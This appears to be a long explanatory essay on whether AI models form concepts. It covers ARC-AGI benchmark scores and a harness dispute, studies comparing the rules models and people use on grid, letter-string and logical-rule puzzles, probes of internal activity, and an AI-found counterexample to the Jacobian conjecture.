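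In December 2025 the best commercial model on version 2, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize also verified a score of 54% for a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which repeatedly revised its solutions and cost $30 per puzzle. Within eight months, models were scoring about 90% without such a system. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores that runs to 20 November 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June, GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

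Version 1 can no longer separate the leading models. Ten entries in the table, starting with Claude Fable 5, have the same score of 98.5%, perhaps because they all fail the same puzzle.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. In a game based on the falling cells, the player would see a grid and a few buttons, and would have to find out what each button does, notice that cells stop when they land on one another, and guess the aim, which might be to build a column up to a marked line. Later levels would add complications.

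An AI player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of the actions it can take. It isn't told what the objects, rules or goal are. Unlike the solver of a grid puzzle, it has to gather its own examples, and it can waste many moves on useless ones. It also has to remember what it has learned, which became the subject of a dispute.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are new to the game. For each completed level, it is

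level score = min(1, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *h* is the human number of actions and *a* is the AI's. If people need 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it scores 25% for the level. If it takes 15, it scores 100%, since there is no bonus for beating people. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more because they require deeper understanding, according to the news site The Decoder, which also reports that squaring the ratio is meant to discourage trial and error. The overall score combines the results of all the games.

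A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved half the games. A player that finished every level but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. The squaring also makes some improvements look larger than they are, because halving the number of actions can quadruple a score.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished, so the 100% means that each game can be solved by some newcomers. OpenAI later estimated from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low human score, but the estimate is plausible because many testers would have missed levels or used more actions than the human baseline.

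At launch, the best verified score was about 0.5%. Two newer models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reviewed 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

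### The dispute over memory

Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness, the software through which the model played.

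The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol kept a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so in long games Sol lost its early observations too.

OpenAI ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, "compaction", summarised older material instead of dropping it. With these settings, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

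Both runs used the same model, so this is good evidence that the official score understated what Sol could do. It is poor evidence for the claim that Sol was better than Opus 5, which the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes to OpenAI. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%), so the comparison probably favors Sol.

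ARC Prize had deliberately used the same plain harness for every company, which makes a model's own weaknesses easier to see and prevents a company from winning through clever software. Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument in his reply. He said a harness custom-made for the benchmark should not be allowed, but general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers were fair. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

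When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its "Standard" harness lets the model decide which notes to carry forward through a game. The "Provider Adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had wanted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

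| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness and made almost no difference with the adapter. It also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions when it reasoned more. All eight runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Under that policy, ARC Prize uses a single run instead of an average, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% could easily be chance.

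OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, a very large gain for two months but much smaller than the headline figure implied.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This was 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In cases Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% less text and were about 3.66 times as fast.

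Her title goes too far, though. The adapter gave Astra a better memory but no information about the rules of any game. Sol had a similar advantage in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3%, though on different games, so Astra must have been much better at using what it remembered. The result with reasoning set to "none" also suggests that preserving hidden reasoning isn't the whole explanation, since there should have been little of it to preserve. Perhaps the model's access to a fuller record of the game mattered more.

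ARC Prize says the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The Standard harness tests whether a model can learn a game when it must choose which notes to keep, and the conditions are the same for every model. A low score could mean that the model failed to infer the rules, or that it inferred them but took poor notes. The adapter is closer to how people use the model, but it makes companies harder to compare because each can supply its own memory system. The adapter score is probably the better guide to whether a model can infer an unfamiliar rule, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly.

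By November the best scores in ARC Prize's table were 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The table doesn't give the harness for each score. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's adapter run, so it seems to show each model's best result under either condition. Astra's 62.7% is the highest of these scores clearly labelled as using the Standard harness, but a later model may well have passed it.

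### Astra's notes

ARC Prize also found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan its actions. In a game labelled s5i5, one note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which ARC Prize says recorded the level, the direction a hub was pointing and the lengths of some mechanisms. Astra also worked out which control performed each operation.

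Notes like these are better evidence about a model's concepts than its score is, because they show how the model divided up the screen. The model received a grid of coloured cells and described a hub with a direction and parts with lengths. A model's notes may not match what determines its moves. But in the Standard harness, a model relies on its notes to retain what it has learned between moves, so bad notes would have lowered its score.

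Two months earlier, engineers had built this way of working into a harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They reported about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize hasn't verified the scores.

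Still, they suggest that models from before Astra could often work out the rules when given a good method. Astra wrote its symbolic models in a harness that prescribed no such method. So some of the progress between July and September may have been in choosing to build a model of the game, rather than in being able to build one.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result "extraordinarily" vindicating. This was predictable, so his admission that Astra looked like "a genuine advance" carries more weight. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, which we can't determine from a score on a single family of games.

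Some of the gains may be narrow. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of version 3 of ARC-AGI became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did. The same concern applies to every model released since March 2026, including Astra. On version 2 of ARC-AGI, Opus 5 scored 90.4% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 60.4%. But on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3.

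Skill at solving grid puzzles from static examples doesn't guarantee skill at the games either, where a model has to explore and find the rules for itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on version 1 and were about two points apart on version 2. On version 3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, though a difference in harness may account for part of that gap.

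The scores are strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can infer many unstated rules from a few examples or from their own experiments, but much weaker evidence of concept formation. "Hub" is an ordinary English word, and Astra may have recognised an unfamiliar object as a case of something it already knew, as a person would. The game's designer had already thought of everything Astra found in s5i5.

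## Tests of which concepts a model has used

A model can get a puzzle right by using a concept that has nothing to do with the puzzle. One network solved most of a set of Raven-style matrices using only the answer choices. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle. Each wrong answer changes one feature, giving choices such as a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black circle. Most of the choices are then large, most are black and most are triangles, so a network that picks the answer with the most common size, shade and shape will nearly always be right.

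That network had learned roughly to "choose the most typical option", but nobody could have told this from its score on the ordinary test, because any set of right answers fits more than one rule. To find out which rule a model used, researchers have asked models to state the rule, changed details of a problem that shouldn't matter, and examined models' internal activity.

### Asking a model for its rule

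ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023, is a set of grid puzzles like those of ARC-AGI but easier for people. Each puzzle focuses on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" or "count". Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 grids to solve.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these puzzles to the reasoning models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one try at each grid and had to state its rule in words along with its answer. The models received the puzzles either as text, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour, or as images. The human results came from the 2023 study, in which people saw pictures and drew their answers.

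In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid of coloured shapes. The researchers sorted the rules into three classes, and the text version of this puzzle produced all of them:

- One person wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude's rule was much the same. The researchers classed both as correct and intended.
- Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits every example, so they classed it as correct but unintended. It gave the wrong answer on the test grid.
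- o3's rule was to remove all the smallest shapes. This doesn't fit every example, so they classed it as incorrect.

The digits only label colors, so their numerical values have no meaning in the puzzle. But the text version gives the model nothing except these digits, and the model can find patterns in them that the puzzle's designer never noticed.

The table gives the results for medium reasoning effort, with the models allowed to run Python code. The three middle columns are shares of the correct grids. The last column gives the share of all 480 answers that came with the intended rule, calculated by combining the paper's figures for correct and incorrect grids.

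| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Intended rule, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
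| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | at least 54.0% |

The human figures are incomplete because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids, and the 2023 study kept no rules for incorrect grids. Of the human rules they could classify, 91.1% were intended.

On text versions of the puzzles, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Its accuracy of 75.6% therefore overstates how often it found the concept the puzzle was about. The same is true of Gemini, but not really of Claude, whose accuracy was close to how often it found the concept. In a run without Python, Claude scored 60.2%, but it would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted grids in other formats, such as ones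 with extra brackets or commas.

On images, accuracy understates how often the models worked out the rule. Gemini stated the intended rule about four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Access to Python, which let o3 run image-processing software, raised its share of correct image grids from 5.6% to 29.2%.

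The result for images is more persuasive coming from Mitchell's group than it would be from enthusiasts, because it suggests that the models were more capable than their scores indicated.

Scores on single concepts also depended on what the solver had to draw. Given the puzzles as text, o3 scored 80% on the "count" puzzles, compared with 61% for people, but 46.7% on "clean up", where people scored 89%. The answer to a counting puzzle is often a short row of cells, while the answer to a "clean up" puzzle must reproduce almost all of the original grid.

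### Whether an unintended concept is a worse one

The researchers don't call the unintended rules wrong, and some of them look quite good. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to change a magenta cell to black if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The paper presents this as a stand-in for the concept of containment. But mathematicians define the outside of a closed curve similarly, as the region that extends without limit, so you could equally call Gemini's rule a precise version of the concept.

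Other unintended rules would fail after a small change to the puzzle. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of the stack as the one with the lowest density, meaning the fewest cells for the size of the rectangle around it. The shapes on top hide some of the bottom shape's cells, so the rule worked on all the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids too. It would fail if a thin ring were on top of the stack. Among the 16 concepts, unintended rules were most common on puzzles like this one, where they made up about 71% of the models' correct rules when the puzzles were given as text.

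Comparing two rules requires a case where they disagree. The label "unintended" can't settle the comparison, since it only means that the designer had something else in mind. The label also depends on judgement. When four researchers independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

The models and people also described the puzzles differently. Among answers with correct grids, people's rules were more likely to contain words such as "object", "shape" and "square", and the models' rules "cell", "row" and "value". This suggests that people divided a grid into objects, while the models divided it into positions and numbers. The comparison isn't fair, though, because people saw pictures and the models saw rows of digits. People might well talk about rows and values too if they had to solve the puzzles from digits, but nobody has tried this.

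A model's stated rule may also not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked each rule against the grid that came with it and found that they matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the format. The models were therefore not simply making up rules with no regard to their answers. But this check can't distinguish between two rules that give the same grid, and those are the cases that matter here. The rules also varied from run to run. When the researchers repeated 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases, although the overall percentages hardly changed. The figures therefore describe a model's tendencies, and a single rule is weak evidence about what concept the model has.

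### Using the same rule in different ways

A model that has a concept should be able to use it, not just describe it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often define a concept correctly and then misapply it. A model might do this because it consistently applies a mistaken idea, or because it has several ideas that conflict. To find out which, the researchers asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked the same model in a separate request whether the result was an example.

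GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. (The paper reports double these rates, so that guessing scores 1.) Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, disagreed with themselves no more than 2% of the time. But R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the other models did, and failed 39% of the time when asked for an example of a concept it had defined correctly. R1 seems to have been consistently mistaken, as Mancoridis and colleagues say people are when they misunderstand something. They didn't give the tasks to people, so none of these figures can be compared with a human error rate.

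Mitchell's group then applied the same approach to grid puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models on the 400 public training puzzles from version 1 of ARC-AGI. For each puzzle, the model had to use the rule in five ways. Take the rule that coloured cells fall until something stops them. The model would have to:

1. write a program that turns any starting grid into the right final grid;
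2. look at five pairs of grids and decide which of them follow the rule;
3. make up a new pair that follows it;
4. repair a faulty pair, for example one with a cell left hanging in mid-air;
5. work backwards from a final grid to a possible starting grid.

The researchers used programs to check the answers, so nobody had to interpret the models' wording. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, which the models can't have trained on.

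| Model | Ordinary test, public puzzles | All five uses, public puzzles | Ordinary test, new puzzles | All five uses, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

Any solver will do worse when it has to succeed five times instead of once. GPT-5.4 passed each of the five tasks on 74% to 85% of the public puzzles. If its successes had been unrelated, it would have passed all five on only 34%, but it did so on 46.6% because it tended to pass or fail a whole puzzle. The order of the models is more informative than the size of the drop. Kimi had the lowest score on the ordinary test, 24 points behind Claude, but the two passed all five tasks about equally often, so the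 ordinary score evidently doesn't measure everything that goes into having a rule.

The paper stresses that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. By its counts, when the five models had written a correct program, together they still misjudged about 7% of the pairs they had to classify, got 10% of the backwards problems wrong, and failed on 16% of the pairs they made up. A person who could write the program would probably make some mistakes too, but making up a valid example ought to be easy for someone who knows the rule. The paper also reports that when a model's program was right and its answer to one of the other tasks was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. This figure is less useful than the error rates, since a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer.

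Beger, Yi and Mitchell mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money, which probably lowered the scores. When they gave Claude no reasoning budget, its score for all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. They also have no human score for comparison, because they didn't ask people to do all five tasks. They kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague could solve it in the ordinary way.

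### Changing a detail that shouldn't matter

Researchers can test which concept a model has used by changing something irrelevant to the intended concept and checking whether the score falls. This doesn't rely on the model's own account of its rule or on the researcher's judgement of that account. The longest-running example uses letter-string puzzles, the kind that Mitchell's program Copycat solved. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu of the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles.

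In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tried the puzzles with invented alphabets. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the solver the new alphabet. For instance, if **b** and **u** trade places, the alphabet begins **a u c d e**. The solver might then be told that **a u c d** changes to **a u c e** and asked what **i j k l** changes to. The answer is **i j k m**, as in the ordinary alphabet.

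On the simplest problems, where changing the alphabet lowered only the models' scores, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. The difference was smaller on harder problems, such as those where the second string ran backwards and had doubled letters, because people did badly on them whatever the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to an early version of this experiment and to a similar one by two other researchers. They thought the models had trouble with counting, not with analogy. Finding the letter two places on in a scrambled alphabet requires knowing each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. Webb and his colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code. It used the code to look up the positions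 without being told to, and then did about as well as people and usually explained the rule accurately.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the relation once it had the positions. But Lewis and Mitchell also found failures that counting doesn't explain. In one test, the solver had to fill the gap in a three-by-three grid of digits. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner, where it had always been, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, even though it could correctly say where the gap was. In another test, the solver had to choose which of two stories was more like a third. In data that Webb and colleagues collected in 2023, GPT-4 got 16 of 18 right when the correct story came first and 11 of 18 when it came second.

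When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in the grids with symbols, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. GPT-4 could therefore apply its method to new symbols, but the method seems to have relied on the answer coming last.

Changing the symbols did lower a later model's scores on a different test. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC-AGI's public evaluation puzzles with characters such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's score on version 1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They suspect that the model had trained on so many of these puzzles in digits that it relied on that format. The model may also just be worse at reading rows of punctuation, which would be a weakness in perception like the ones they found with images.

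By November 2026, scrambling the alphabet no longer caused the better models difficulty. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems from the test Webb and colleagues had used. Half the problems involved neighbouring letters, and half involved letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
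|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People had scored 51.5% on the harder half in the earlier study, so every model except GLM-5.3 beat them. Some models' scores varied widely between types of problem. Qwen got 62.67% overall on the harder half, which has six types, but only 3% on the type where the solver has to find a letter that is out of sequence and replace it.

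GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's best model when Long and colleagues published this result, so the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. But the problems all use the same scrambled alphabet and have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them, in which case the problems are no longer unfamiliar. A proper repeat of the experiment would need a new scrambled alphabet each time.

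### How people and models learn a rule

Comparing learners' mistakes can reveal more about their concepts than comparing their scores, because learners with different rules tend to make different mistakes. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used this approach at Brown University in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. The study appeared in the February 2026 issue of the Journal of Memory and Language, according to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*.

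The models took a test that other researchers had given to people in 2016. The learner has to work out the rule that defines a made-up word such as "wudsy". It sees a set of up to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape, decides which ones are wudsy, and then receives the right answers before the next set. There are 25 sets for each rule. Of the 112 rules, 34 can be stated using only "and", "or" and "not" to combine features, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 require comparing objects within a set, as in "the same shape as a yellow object". People saw pictures, and the models received descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle".

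By the last quarter of the objects, people were right 93.2% of the time on the simpler rules. GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time and Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, 96.9%. On the rules that involve comparisons, people scored 79.2%, Gemma 78.4% and GPT-4 73.7%.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before each set. On the simpler rules, its answers matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but by the end it had found the true rule, or an equivalent one, in only 44.1% of cases. It never did so for rules that involve comparisons. When the true rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 ended with "small triangle or rectangle", which fitted only 70% of the answers it had received. In another case, the true rule included everything except circles that aren't blue. GPT-4's rule was "rectangle or triangle", which wrongly excludes blue circles but still gave the right answer for 93% of the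 objects. A learner can therefore score highly with the wrong concept if the cases that would reveal the error are rare.

The 2016 researchers also built a program that found 82.4% of the simpler rules. It started with a set of logical operations and estimated which combination of them was most probable. There is no such figure for people, but when participants were asked to describe the rules, their descriptions were much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be following. GPT-4's poor descriptions may likewise understate what it had learned. Its accuracy on the simpler rules fell from 98.7% to 93.4% when it had to state a rule first, so asking for the rule may have changed the behaviour that the rule was meant to explain.

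In a third experiment, the researchers trained Gemma further on people's answers. The Debrief reports that it then accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects and did better than the program with built-in logic. Its accuracy also rose and fell at many of the same points as people's. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a similar result on data from the same 2016 experiment. A neural network first trained to imitate the logical programs and then adjusted to human answers predicted people's choices better than any of 21 purely logical models.

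Both networks were trained on human answers, so these results don't show that a language model learns rules as people do without such training. They do suggest that exact logic is an imperfect description of how people learn rules. If people also use approximations such as "rectangle or triangle", it is unfair to mark a model down for using them.

Equal accuracy can also come from very different methods. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people learned from examples alone up to 250 procedures for changing a list of numbers, such as removing certain items. An earlier program needed years of engineering to do about as well as people, and its designers tested it only on the 100 easier procedures. It searched up to 500,000 candidate programs for each new example, and people presumably consider far fewer.

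### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity offers evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published *ConceptARC at Scale*, the largest study of internal activity on grid puzzles. They first built a generator that could produce thousands more puzzles, because ConceptARC had been public since 2023 and has only ten for each concept.

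The generator assembles each puzzle from a layout, a selector and an action. The layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells scattered inside and outside it. The selector determines which cells change, such as those inside the rectangle, and the action is what happens to them, such as turning green. Changing the selector to "above the rectangle" turns a puzzle about inside and outside into one about above and below, with the same action. The researchers made 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, checked all 1,600 by hand, and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Someone who hadn't seen the labels assigned the intended concept to 96.75% of the puzzles.

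Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, enough to measure how reliably a model applies a rule. The best of the eight language models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. As with the five uses of a rule, some of this drop is expected because getting every grid right is harder than getting one right. But with the same chance of success on every grid, the model would have solved all ten only about 1% of the time, so it must have had a dependable rule for a fair number of puzzles. On most of the others, it had a rule that worked for only some grids, or it made mistakes applying a good rule. The puzzles were mostly sound, since in 68.88% of them each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

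Scores varied widely by concept: Qwen got 83.27% on "center" but only 33.30% on "count". On the original ConceptARC, "count" was among o3's higher-scoring concepts, but the new puzzles often show the number as coloured stripes drawn over the grid, which may be harder to produce than a separate bar. In both sets, the "count" score partly measures how well a model can draw the answer.

Three examples may also be too few for some learners. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on the examples alone, and it got 17.59% of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three, it got 77.4% right and fully solved 58.3% of the puzzles, better than any of the language models with three examples. The network could learn these rules, but not well from a few cases, which is what the puzzles are meant to test.

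To see how a language model represents a puzzle, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just after it had processed the third example. They averaged this activity over eight different sets of examples for each puzzle. Then they checked whether each puzzle's average was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action or one with a different action. If the model's activity didn't depend on the action, the puzzle with the same action would be closer 50% of the time. They repeated the comparison for layouts, selectors and concepts.

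Puzzles with similar layouts were closest together in Qwen's early layers, while puzzles with the same action were closest in the middle layers. At the peak, puzzles with the same action were closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the same concept, 62.5% for the same layout and 57.7% for the same selector. So a puzzle about recolouring things inside a box tended to be closer to one about recolouring things above a line than to one about deleting things inside a box.

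Puzzles with the same action also tend to look alike, which could have produced this result without any abstraction. The researchers tested for this by comparing only puzzles whose grids were similar in size, colours and number of changed cells. The figure for actions fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Using the visual features without the model gave about 60%. Qwen evidently represented something that these puzzles share beyond their appearance.

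"Recolour" and "remove" are concepts too, since they group different cases and support predictions about new ones, so the finding doesn't show that the model learned operations instead of concepts. Eight of the 16 official concepts, such as "copy" and "clean up", are also kinds of action. The other eight mostly determine which objects to change, and someone who has to produce the final grid might reasonably pay more attention to what happens to those objects. We also don't know how people would group the puzzles, because nobody asked them to. The finding shows only that the model differs from the benchmark's designers, who may have had different priorities from an ordinary solver.

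Unlike the researchers who studied the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Mondorf and colleagues observed the model's activity without changing it. They call the link between that activity and the model's behaviour correlational. A model could group puzzles by action without using those groups to solve them. Mondorf and colleagues suggest shifting a puzzle's representation towards another group to see whether the model then performs that group's action.

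They chose models that anyone can download so that others could repeat the work, but Qwen3.5-27B is well behind the best commercial models of late 2026. Anyone can rerun the 1,600 puzzles on GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, but only the companies that own those models can examine their internal activity this way.

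## Whether AI has formed new concepts in mathematics and science

The designer of a grid puzzle already knows its rule, so a solver can at best rediscover it, whereas nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics. AI systems settled many open problems in the second half of 2026, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. But a new result doesn't always need a new concept. For example, a computer can find a larger prime number than any yet known without changing the concept of a prime.

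A candidate for a new concept should meet four conditions:

- Nobody gave it to the system, and it wasn't already in the literature.
- Someone can state it separately from the proof or program in which it first appeared.
- It simplifies or unifies, by shortening an explanation or bringing together cases that people had treated separately.
- Other people reuse it, preferably on problems it wasn't made for.

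The concept of prime numbers, which Lenat's program AM reached in the 1970s, meets all of these criteria except novelty. A page of random symbols would be new, but it wouldn't simplify anything and nobody would reuse it.

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, tries to make conditions like these exact. Hu starts from parity bits, which computers use to recover lost data. For the bits 1, 0 and 1, a fourth bit records whether their sum is odd or even, so any one of the four can be worked out from the other three. Hu requires the same of concepts, so a short program must be able to recover each part of an experience from the other parts. A "concept" that copies everything else would pass this test, so Hu also measures how much longer the separate descriptions are than a single description of the whole, and prefers concepts that add little length. Good concepts are also easy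 to pass on, as when a few examples are enough to teach someone what an avocado is. No program can calculate the shortest possible description in general, so nobody can use this definition to grade a proof, but it does give a reason to care whether an idea is compact and whether other people can pick it up.

### A counterexample without an explanation

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's language model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

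The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends two distant points to the same place either, and another map of the same kind can always undo it. Fable's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). This disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but it remains open in two.

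Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a few minutes, but it is hard to see how anyone could have found it. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, estimates the odds against finding it by blind search. For a map of this complexity, some 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, but the three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

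The explanation that mathematicians found afterwards starts with school algebra. The cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) is the product of a linear factor and a quadratic in three ways:

- (*x* − 1) times (*x*² − 5*x* + 6);
- (*x* − 2) times (*x*² − 4*x* + 3);
- (*x* − 3) times (*x*² − 3*x* + 2).

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if you change the first pair very slightly, the root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor, so you can recover the new pair from its product. A counterexample needs a map like this one, which always gives nearby pairs different products but gives some distant pairs the same product.

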